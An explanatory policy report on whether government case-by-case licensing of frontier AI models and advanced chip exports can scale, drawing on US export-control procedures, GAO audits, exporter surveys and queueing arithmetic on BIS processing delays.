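# Can Case-by-Case Licensing Scale to Frontier AI? Regulators' Capacity and the Alternatives

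## What case-by-case licensing is and why capacity matters

Case-by-case licensing requires a government to approve each transaction before it goes ahead. Governments use it for exports of sensitive technology, and they use similar systems of prior approval for drugs and nuclear plants. Since 2023, researchers and some AI executives have proposed government approval for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The US government already requires licenses for many foreign sales of the advanced chips used to train and run such models.

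Each approval takes an official's time and judgment, so a licensing system can handle only as many applications as its staff can review. An overloaded office may delay harmless products for months or approve dangerous ones because nobody had time to examine them properly. Someone can support licensing in principle and still doubt that any existing agency could run it for AI.

Two units of the US Commerce Department matter most here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, inspects some foreign buyers and investigates violations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.

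A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The official definition, in BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to the export regulations, also covers uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Advanced chips are a standard example, because the same processor can serve a commercial data center or help a foreign army build AI-powered weapons. Export officials can't tell from the chip itself how it will be used, so they spend a lot of effort on the buyer.

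### Licenses, notices and bans

An individual license is the government's permission for one named transaction, granted after officials review an application. Under BIS rules, it covers only the items, end uses and parties that the application describes. For physical goods, it also fixes a quantity and a total value. It generally lasts four years, and the holder cannot transfer it to another company without written approval. An exporter that wants to add a new customer has to apply again. This narrow scope lets officials weigh each party's reliability and check it against intelligence reports, but their workload grows with the volume of trade.

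A general license permits every transaction that meets published conditions, without an application for each. In US export rules, most general licenses are called "license exceptions". By using one, an exporter certifies that it has met the conditions, according to BIS's *Part 740*, and it must keep records. For example, the exception for shipments of limited value lets a company send certain goods to a long list of countries if the value of the order stays under a set limit, and no official looks at the order first. BIS can revoke any exception without notice and can order a shipment back from a foreign port, but it first has to find out that something is wrong.

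A notification duty requires a company to tell the government before it acts and, in its pure form, lets the company proceed without waiting for an answer. Real rules can be harder to classify. Under Notification Advanced Computing, a US exception for advanced chips, the exporter files the notice through the same electronic system as a license application. The guidance in BIS's *License exceptions* limits each notice to one end user and six items, and BIS issues an authorization number only if it approves the notice. The exception is legally a general license, but for the official who has to read the notice, it is closer to a short license application.

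A ban prohibits a whole class of transactions. In January 2025, for instance, BIS prohibited certain sales and imports of internet-connected vehicles containing specified Chinese or Russian hardware or software. The example comes from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. A ban needs investigators but hardly any reviewers. It also blocks harmless transactions that a reviewer would have let through.

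The current export system depends on most transactions not needing review. According to BIS, only "a relatively small percentage" of the exports that the regulations cover need a license application. Requiring an individual license for every frontier model, or for every foreign sale of an advanced chip, would subject a whole category of products to the review that export law otherwise reserves for a minority of exports.

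### Selling compute and releasing a model

Proposals to license AI often fail to distinguish compute sales from model releases, which pose different problems for a reviewer. A compute sale supplies the processing power that AI needs, either as chips shipped to a buyer or as remote access to chips in someone else's data center. A model release makes a trained model available. The developer may publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run it. It may keep the weights private and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Or it may give access to foreign nationals, including its own employees.

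The reviewer of a compute sale mostly asks who the buyer is, what the chips are for, and whether they might end up somewhere else. Export officials have long asked the same about radars and other dual-use equipment. Chips are also countable, and few companies make the best ones. Belfield (2024) builds on this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggesting that governments could let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight of what it trained on them. The argument assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous, visible data centers, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it.

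Before approving a model's release, a reviewer has to judge what the model could do if misused and whether the developer's safeguards will hold. Because the form of release also matters, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat approvals for training, publishing weights and access through a programming interface as separate controls. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator therefore cannot reverse the effects of mistakenly approving open publication, whereas it can attach conditions to hosted access and tighten them later.

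Export law already covers some access by foreign nationals through the concept of a deemed export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This applies, for example, when an engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a California laboratory. BIS defines "release" to include letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, as well as spoken or written exchanges about it. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents. The concept suits a developer's staff, who may see the code, better than its customers, who see only the answers to their questions.

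### From the 2023 proposals to the first order

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by 24 contributors at AI companies, universities and policy institutes, made the most detailed early case for licensing frontier models. It proposed safety standards for developers and several ways to enforce them, of which licensing was the strictest. A license requirement keeps a model off the market until its developer has shown that it complies, whereas ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken a rule. The paper cited aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where companies already need such permission.

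They described two points at which a license might apply. A deployment license would work like drug approval, allowing wide release only after proper testing. A development license would apply earlier, because a model can leak or do harm through internal use before launch, and might require protection against theft before training starts. They had fewer precedents for development licenses, including the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the federal controls on people who handle dangerous pathogens. They also thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that requiring it for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

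Later proposals described how licensing would work. Under Belfield's "release gate", regulators would decide whether to allow deployment based on independent test results. If the results left doubt, they could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Mark and Scher drew on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gives separate permission to build a reactor and to run it, and on the Food and Drug Administration, which deals with a drug's maker at several stages of development. They expected the law to allow such a scheme for AI but warned that administrative procedure might be too slow.

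The US government first licensed AI models in June 2026, using export law. A Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the concept of a deemed export can cover these restrictions, since BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release.

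The order also lacked a published standard to judge a model against, which the 2023 authors had taken for granted. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". He contrasted it with an essay from the same month by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky, but with protection against arbitrary decisions. The missing standard matters for capacity as well as fairness, because without a standard officials have to work out afresh in each case what would count as safe enough.

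In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues called sufficient expertise among regulators "crucial", and their reason went beyond speed. They argued that a regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees comes to depend on them for information and may end up serving their interests. They suggested independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen. They considered programs that place technologists in government promising but probably not enough.

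They asked still more of the outside experts who test the models. These testers need long experience with the most advanced systems, because drawing out what a new model can do is often an "art". The testers also need deep access to the model, money, and enough time, because a shallow review can give false reassurance. In 2023, most tests for dangerous capabilities were improvised for each model. The authors hoped for standardized tests that would rely less on an evaluator's judgment and make reviewers easier to train and replace.

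### Four tests of scale

Whether licensing can scale to frontier AI depends on how many decisions the regulator must make, how long each one takes, how many qualified people are available to make them, and how good the decisions are when the regulator is busy.

The number of licensing decisions looks small for models. Belfield counted perhaps five to ten companies that mattered, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year. That would mean at most 20 runs a year, compared with the tens of thousands of export applications that BIS receives. But one training run could require several decisions, because developers often update a model after release, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside reviewers to assess such changes before they took effect.

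The number of cases also depends on what one approval covers. When the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design, the manufacturer can seek permission to build any number of copies. An individual export license, by contrast, covers named parties. If a regulator applied that kind of license literally to a chatbot with millions of foreign users, it would have too many cases to handle, even with only one model to review.

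Time per decision has to include both the hours a reviewer spends on a file and the days the applicant waits. A file that needs ten hours of review can sit for three months. US export rules set a limit of 90 calendar days for resolving an application or sending it to the president, though several circumstances pause the count. For a developer, the wait may matter more than the review hours, because a model loses commercial value as competitors catch up.

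A bigger budget does not automatically produce more reviewers. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 while the number of positions in its licensing arm barely changed; much of the growth went to enforcement and to a new office for technology supply chains. Money is also of limited use if few people have the necessary skills and most of them work for the companies under review.

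Quality is the hardest of the four to measure, because outsiders rarely learn when officials approve a dangerous export or refuse a harmless one. GAO examined the review process instead. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review many applications alongside BIS, and GAO found that they lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials at those departments also said that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or clashed with standard terms. Extra staff alone would not fix the weak information-sharing and consultation, which GAO concluded had compromised the integrity of the reviews.

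A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, sometimes because of the same rule. If a reviewing department gives BIS no recommendation within 30 days, the regulations deem it to have no objection. This keeps applications moving, but it also applies when the department was too busy to read the file.

Chip sales and model releases are likely to strain a regulator in different ways. Chip applications can be numerous but resemble one another, so an office with clear rules and enough trained staff can work through them. Model reviews may be few, but each one requires people who can find out what a new system can do. Hiring more licensing officers would shorten a queue of chip applications but do little for a shortage of people who can test a frontier model.

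## How a US export license application is reviewed

An export license application must be resolved or sent to the president within 90 days of when BIS registers it in its electronic processing system. *Part 750* of BIS's export regulations, which covers application processing, divides the 90 days into stages, each with its own limit.

### First review and referral

BIS has nine days for the first stage, in which it checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly and asks for any missing information. It may also settle the case then by approving the application, announcing that it intends to deny it, or returning it because the sale needs no license. Otherwise it sends the application, with its own analysis, to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State at the same time. Each department can tell BIS in advance which types of application it does not need to see.

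The departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and may propose conditions. Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation. Defense and State also cover "regional stability", the heading under which the regulations control advanced AI chips. Before answering, a department can consult interagency groups of specialists. The regulations name four, for missiles, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites, but none for advanced computing.

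A department that wants to stop a sale must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If it objects but does not provide these by the deadline, its objection lapses and it is treated as if it had not replied.

Reviewers look at the item, the end user, the end use and the risk of diversion. The item's classification determines which rules apply, so for a chip they compare processing speed and memory bandwidth with limits in the regulations. They also assess the parties to the sale and decide whether the declared use is acceptable. Diversion means the item ends up with someone other than the approved end user. A buyer of AI chips can resell them, or keep them and rent out remote access to a company that could not have bought them.

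Reviewers may have a lot of information to assess. BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must report the chips' performance, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

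The regulations also set the reviewers' starting position. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers expect to refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. They start without that presumption under "case-by-case review", in the narrower sense that US rules give the term. The January rule moved sales of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter supplies the required certifications. This makes approval more likely, but it also means reviewers have more to weigh than when they expect to refuse.

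### Disputes between departments

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which includes officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA also attend. The committee does not vote. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and has 14 days from the deadline for submitting them to decide. The applicant can present its case in person.

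A department that rejects the chair's decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The committee, made up of officials at about the level of assistant secretary, decides by majority vote within 11 days. The losing side then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the secretaries of the same four departments, which also has 11 days to decide. After that, a dissenting department has five days to appeal to the president.

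At their longest, these stages add up to exactly 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5), so a dispute that goes through every stage can meet the 90-day limit only if nobody is late. The regulations set no deadline for the president.

An official whose appointment needs Senate consent must sign an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any later one. A reviewer who disagrees with a decision therefore has to persuade a busy superior to appeal, which probably keeps most disputes at the lower levels.

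### Stopped clocks and missed deadlines

An exporter can wait longer than the 90 days because the clock stops while the exporter answers questions, considers proposed conditions, or has agreed to a delay. The clock can also stop while officials verify a foreign buyer before approving the sale, seek another government's assurance about how the buyer will use the item, or consult foreign governments under an international arrangement.

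Some of these pauses have time limits. Officials must request a check on a buyer within five days of deciding they need it, and finish analyzing the result within five days. Otherwise the time counts toward the 90 days. The check itself can take much longer without counting toward the 90 days.

Nothing happens automatically to an application when the deadline passes. BIS treats a reviewing department that does not respond as having no objection, but an exporter cannot treat BIS's own silence as approval. President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995) set the steps and time limits, and it gave exporters no right they could enforce against the government. Congress later wrote the timetable into law, but in practice an exporter whose case is overdue mostly has to keep waiting.

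The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology exporters between January and March 2026. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Some firms had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stood.

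The survey is weak evidence about exporters in general. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to respond. It also cannot show how many cases broke the 90-day rule, because the firms may have included days that do not count toward the 90. Still, it suggests that long waits are common among the companies most affected by chip controls.

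Several respondents thought that BIS was holding applications for certain countries, mainly China, at the final approval stage until its leaders gave policy guidance. This is possible because an application can wait at several internal stages after the reviewers agree and the technical work is done. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to speed up licensing, lists a licensing officer's sign-off, a countersignature and validation among these stages.

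### Approval, conditions, denial and return

A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, denial or a return without action. Conditions let officials permit a sale while limiting what they consider its most dangerous aspects. A condition might bar the buyer from sharing controlled technology with employees from particular countries. According to GAO, departments often attach conditions about sending certain technologies to China. Reviewers said such conditions take considerable effort to write because they have to fit each transaction.

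If BIS intends to deny an application, it must notify the exporter within five days. The notice must give the legal basis for the denial, the reasons as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

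A return without action means that officials have made no judgment on the sale, usually because the application lacks information or contains errors. The exporter can correct it and apply again, but BIS treats the corrected version as a new application and restarts the review period. One sale can therefore appear in the records as two short cases, even if the exporter waited a long time overall.

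### GAO's audit of the reviews

In its June 2025 audit, GAO examined how well the departments work together. The auditors read operating procedures from BIS and Defense, interviewed officials at all four departments, and compared what they found with federal standards for internal control. Their evidence on the reviews did not include a random sample of license files, so the audit identifies faults in the process but cannot show how often they affect decisions.

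Reviewers can miss relevant information because it is spread across separate computer systems. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, the Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS). The other departments receive them through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system, and enter their recommendations there. BIS also writes background reports on foreign buyers, but keeps them on a separate classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know such a report exists, and so may not search for it.

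Some reviewers admitted that they had sometimes recommended denial just to get more information about an application. When departments disagree, BIS circulates additional information by classified email before the dispute meeting. This tactic takes up a committee's time, delays the exporter, and makes the voting record harder to interpret, because a recommendation to deny may mean only that the reviewer wanted more information.

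BIS suggested changing CUESS so that documents could pass into USXPORTS, and creating a shared portal for classified information. But BIS considered new features in USXPORTS the Defense Department's responsibility, so even software fixes would require departments to cooperate.

The audit also found that the departments disagreed over conditions they had already settled. Defense said BIS had removed conditions agreed in the Operating Committee from seven licenses, for buyers in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said that the conditions on three of these repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that those on the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS told GAO that it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two of the seven.

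BIS based the removals on a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014, which was meant to keep unnecessary conditions off licenses. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and denied that it allowed BIS to act without consulting them. They had learned of the removals while looking through old licenses for precedents.

BIS may have been right that the five sets of conditions added nothing. Exporters had complained of confusion when licenses restated rules found elsewhere, and seven licenses chosen by a critic are weak evidence about the tens of thousands that BIS handles. But reviewers can disagree about whether a condition is redundant, and BIS gave them no chance to do so. A department that can't rely on an agreed condition also has less reason to compromise next time.

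BIS said that since 2023 it had sent such disagreements to dispute resolution instead of removing conditions itself. GAO doubted that this would solve the problem, because the seven licenses had already been through dispute resolution. GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing their conditions and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce accepted both recommendations.

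### A hypothetical AI cluster

Suppose an American company wants to sell 20,000 AI chips to a Malaysian firm that is building a data center and will rent out the computing power. The firm's largest customer will be a start-up registered in Singapore whose ownership is unclear. The sale needs a license under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, because BIS considers Malaysia one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. An American-owned buyer could avoid this requirement by meeting certain reporting conditions.

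The start-up's ownership could trigger another license requirement. The same rule covers data centers anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing speed. If each chip is rated at 15,000 units, the threshold is 800 chips, or 4% of the cluster. Reviewers would also need to know whether the operator has linked this data center to others, because the rule adds up computing power across linked sites.

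The table shows what each step of the review would require.

| Step | Scarce expertise needed | Agreement between departments needed | Effect of more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the application and check that it is complete | No | No | Faster |
| Verify the chips' performance and the links between data centers | Yes, in chips and data center networks | No | Faster if the new staff have these skills |
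| Trace the owners of the operator and the start-up | Yes, in foreign companies and intelligence | No | Faster if the new staff can open the classified files |
| Check the buyer in Malaysia | Yes, in inspection | No, but Malaysia may have to cooperate | Faster only where inspectors are the bottleneck |
| Prepare each department's recommendation | Yes, in military and foreign policy risks | No | Faster |
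| Write and adopt conditions on remote access | Yes, in how cloud providers monitor customers | Yes | Faster drafting, but not faster agreement |
| Resolve disputes in committee | Some, to brief the decision-makers | Yes | Little |
| Give final approval | No, if the reviewers have done their work | No, unless policy is unsettled | Little if leaders are holding the case |

Suppose the analysts cannot establish who owns the start-up. Defense wants to limit it to 400 chips and require monthly usage records, while State thinks the operator's written promise is enough. An engineer can explain whether the operator could hide extra use by splitting it among several accounts, but the departments have to decide how much risk the United States should accept for a large sale and good relations with Malaysia. More technical evidence may not help them agree.

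Hiring helps most with work that officials can divide among themselves. Ten qualified analysts can investigate ten buyers at once, so doubling their number could roughly halve a backlog. The exporters in the CSIS survey complained of long waits before BIS assigned an officer and of too little semiconductor expertise. More licensing officers would shorten those waits but not necessarily add expertise.

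Committees are harder to expand. One chair decides all the cases that reach the Operating Committee, and appeals go to a few senior officials with many other duties. More analysts could prepare better briefings for them but could not give them more time. Hiring more staff would also not release applications that BIS's leaders were holding until they had settled their policy toward a country.

Extra reviewers outside BIS could slow some cases, though they might also improve the decisions. With more staff, a department that had been letting the 30-day deadline pass would read more files and probably object more often, which would send more cases to the Operating Committee.

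## License volumes, staff and processing times

BIS processed 24,782 export license applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, a rise of 53%. (A US fiscal year ends on September 30.) Its licensing arm, Export Administration, had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. That is about 114 applications per position at the start of the period and 174 at the end.

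Many of these employees do not review licenses, so a licensing officer handles more than 174 applications a year. Export Administration also writes export rules, tells exporters which category their products fall into, and helps investigators work out whether a past shipment needed a license. It runs the investigations that come before national-security tariffs on imports such as steel.

If all 218 people had spent 225 working days a year only reviewing licenses, they could have given each application about 1.3 working days in 2023, down from about two in 2013. Officials at other departments also spend time on applications. An average case takes weeks, so for most of that time nobody at BIS can be working on it.

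A day or so may be enough to review an application for a familiar product and a known buyer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, almost half of that year's applications covered firearms or military goods, such as aircraft parts, whose licensing had moved to BIS from the State Department. Closer scrutiny of buyers is rare. The bureau's intelligence unit supplied information on 629 applications in fiscal 2023, fewer than 2% of the total. In fiscal 2025, BIS made only 54 checks on foreign buyers before shipment. A large sale of AI chips to an unfamiliar data center operator would need this closer scrutiny.

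### Slower decisions on fewer applications

Since fiscal 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has processed fewer license applications and taken longer to process them. The figures below come from its *FY 2022 Annual Report*, its fiscal 2023 report and its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which gives license figures by calendar year.

| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time | Disputes reviewed by the Operating Committee |
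|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 days | 446 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days | 614 |
| Calendar 2024 | Not published | 60 days | Not published |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days | Not published |

Application volume cannot explain the slowdown, because BIS handled a third more applications in fiscal 2022 and took 37 days on average. The Trump administration also does not seem solely responsible, since 22 of the 24 days added since fiscal 2023 had appeared by 2024, when President Biden was still in office.

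The public record is thinnest for 2024, the year that matters most. Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking BIS for its 2024 annual report in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The 2025 report includes the 60-day figure as a comparison but gives no volume or breakdown for it.

BIS showed signs of strain before 2024, first in its more difficult work. Between fiscal 2022 and 2023, the number of disputes that reached the Operating Committee rose by 38%, although BIS processed fewer applications. The average response time for exporters' product classification requests, which require technical knowledge to answer, rose from 141 days to 201. The average time for a license rose by only one day in the same period.

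### What exporters report

In surveys, exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. In the CSIS survey, 56% of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey went out through three trade associations whose members want faster licensing, and 94% of respondents were large firms, so it provides little evidence about small companies with simple exports. Two-thirds of respondents also said that reviews had become significantly slower over the previous 12 months, a period in which BIS's published average barely changed.

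*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng) reports a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Like the CSIS survey, it had 31 respondents, and some may have answered both. Two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable applications had previously taken one to three months.

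The council's respondents do business in China, which makes their cases harder than average. Its question also captures a firm's slowest applications, whereas CSIS asked for averages, so a company with 50 quick approvals and one application pending for 18 months would count among the 31%. Even so, a wait that long is hard to reconcile with a 90-day limit, even allowing for periods when the clock is paused.

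Licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from members including Intel and AMD. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, compares this with the 38-day average for fiscal 2023.

That comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure covers a small group of sensitive orders, while the 38-day figure covers a wide range of goods, from rifles to aircraft parts.

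### BIS's defense

BIS presents its slower reviews as more careful. Kessler (2026), the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the bureau, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that licenses "were being rubber-stamped" under the previous administration, even for sensitive technologies. BIS also points out that its 62-day average is well under 90 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown late in 2025.

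The bureau's main evidence concerns the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive US goods without a license. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to companies on the list, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16.

This is a large change in policy, and someone who thought the earlier approvals were dangerous would consider it an improvement in quality. But it explains little about processing times, because 2,100 licenses are little more than 1% of the applications filed over four years, at around 40,000 a year, and refusing a sale need not take longer than approving it. BIS's report for 2025 omits the total numbers of applications approved, denied and returned, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers have become stricter with other buyers.

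The comparison with the legal limit of 90 days is even weaker, because that limit applies to each application, and an average of 62 days can include thousands that took more than 90.

### How a 62-day average can hide year-long waits

Suppose an agency decides 90 applications in 30 days each and another 10 in 350 days each. The average is 62 days, although no applicant waited close to that time. A company whose products always fall among the 10 would wait almost a year for each decision, even though a company that sells ordinary goods would find the agency quick.

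Slow cases also accumulate because each one stays open for so long. If applications kept arriving in the same proportions, the 10 slow cases would make up more than half of the files open on a typical day. A survey that asks companies about their pending applications will therefore heavily overrepresent slow cases.

Now suppose the agency puts the 10 difficult applications on hold and never decides them. Its average falls to 30 days because it counts only finished cases, as BIS does. An application held for a year doesn't affect BIS's average until BIS decides it, and then the whole year counts. If BIS cleared a batch of old cases, its average would rise that year even though its performance had improved.

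BIS and the exporters can therefore both be reporting accurately. To see how many applicants wait a long time, outsiders would need the number of pending cases, their ages and the median time for finished cases. The 2026 licensing-efficiency bill in the U.S. Congress would make BIS report how many applications are on hold and the average and median processing times, counted from the day the exporter first submits an application. Warren's letter asked for the numbers of applications received and processed, which would show whether the backlog is growing.

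### Estimating the number of open cases

Even without these data, a formula from the study of queues gives a rough idea of BIS's caseload. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, is:

cases in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days each, or about 1.44 million days in total. Dividing by 365 gives roughly 3,950 applications open on a typical day. The same calculation for 2025, with 30,500 applications averaging 62 days, gives about 5,180. By this estimate, BIS had nearly a third more open cases in 2025, although it processed a fifth fewer applications.

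The law holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases, but using it this way assumes that about as many applications leave as arrive over the period, and that the average reflects the time all of them spend waiting. Fiscal 2023 may have come close to meeting both conditions. In 2025, applications were probably arriving faster than BIS finished them, and the average left out the oldest ones, so the estimate of 5,180 is likely too low.

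BIS appears to have fallen behind on license applications in 2025. People familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of applications fell by 15%. If BIS processed as many applications in 2024 as it received that year, these percentages imply that it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed 30,500, so the queue grew by some 4,000 over the year. Both percentages come from anonymous sources, so this is only an indication of scale.

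But it fits other reporting. *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (Marine Link, August 2025), a Reuters article, described thousands of stalled applications and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

### Why waits grow so quickly in a busy office

Little's law can estimate how many cases are waiting but not how the wait would change if an office lost staff or took on more work. That depends on utilization, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. In the simplest model of a queue, with utilization written as u:

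average wait = service time × u / (1 − u)

Service time is the time spent working on a case, and the wait is the time before that work begins. The average wait is 4 times the service time at 80% utilization, 9 times at 90%, and 19 times at 95%. A case that needs 1.3 days of work would wait about 5 working days at 80% utilization and 25 at 95%.

Applications arrive unevenly, so queues form even in an office with time to spare. Reviewers who run out of applications on a quiet Tuesday can't save the spare hours for a busy Thursday. The closer an office runs to full capacity, the less time it has to catch up, and at full capacity the queue grows without end.

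The model assumes one reviewer, applications that arrive at random, and cases that vary widely in length. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same utilization, because a long case holds up only one of its members, but its waits also climb steeply as utilization nears 100%. The model leaves out the time other departments spend on a referred case. It also leaves out applications that officials have chosen not to decide, which would wait just as long if the office had few other cases.

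Nobody outside BIS can tell where it is on this curve, and BIS may not know either. GAO found that BIS's workload statistics show the number of tasks but not how long they take. A 2016 study did measure task times, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who worked on it have left. BIS produced another assessment in 2024 but did not give GAO the model behind it.

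The missing utilization figure greatly affects the estimated wait. According to the Bloomberg article, nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff have left since the budget request of March 2024, while applications fell by 15%. If nobody had replaced those who left, each remaining employee would have about 5% more work. If the office started at 80% utilization, that would raise the average wait from 4 times the service time to about 5. If it started at 90%, the wait would rise from 9 times the service time to about 17. At 95%, the extra work would bring the office so close to its limit that it might never catch up.

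### What caused the slowdown

Exporters, lawyers and former officials blame the delays on staff departures, the shutdown, policy holds and the Under Secretary's insistence on final approval. Their accounts mostly concern 2025, so they don't explain why the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. BIS has not publicly explained that earlier rise. The chip controls of October 2022 and the restrictions on Russia probably made cases harder, but both were in force during fiscal 2023, when the average was still 38 days.

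Bloomberg reported that at least 15 licensing officers left BIS in 2025, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licensing, and that 10 of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands. Its reporter compared LinkedIn profiles with the bureau's website and interviewed people who knew of the changes. Federal personnel data show that BIS as a whole lost 101 people, or 19%, after 2024. The person familiar with BIS's operations said that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked. Even if so, their departure would have reduced the number of applications the bureau could handle.

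A rough calculation supports this explanation for the fall in output. With about 175 of the 218 people remaining, 30,500 applications come to about 174 per person, the same as in 2023. The match is partly luck, since people left gradually and BIS hired some replacements. The departures also removed experience, which a head count does not measure. At the same time, BIS was opening more than a dozen tariff investigations, which draw on the same part of the organization.

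The shutdown accounts for less. If all work had stopped for 43 days, the roughly 5,200 open cases would each have been delayed by 43 days, and the 3,600 or so that arrived during the shutdown by about half as much on average. That averages about 10 days across the year's 30,500 applications. BIS says only that reviews slowed, so the true effect was probably smaller. Without the shutdown, the average processing time in 2025 might have been slightly shorter than in 2024. But the shutdown came in the last quarter, months after exporters had begun to complain. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, links the slower processing to both the shutdown and staff turnover without trying to separate their effects.

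Deliberate holds began earlier. In February 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS had put applications on hold and hoped to return to normal as political appointees arrived. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) described an unannounced review of new applications, led by an official who seemed to have little experience with export controls. Bloomberg's reporter saw photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, which showed that a processing pause was still in effect in March. At the 2025 rate of about 84 applications a day, a complete stop would add about 2,500 cases a month to the backlog.

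Later holds seem to have fallen mainly on sales to China. In the CSIS survey, the median firm that exported mainly to China reported an average review of 210 days, against 135 days for the other firms. Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of China cases, which have long been slower. The South China Morning Post reported that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, told Congress they had averaged about 77 days when the average for all cases was about 40. Holds on China sales do not explain all the delays, since the other exporters still reported 135 days, though only seven firms are behind that figure. A trade consultant also told Reuters of delays to sensors and radars bound for Latin America.

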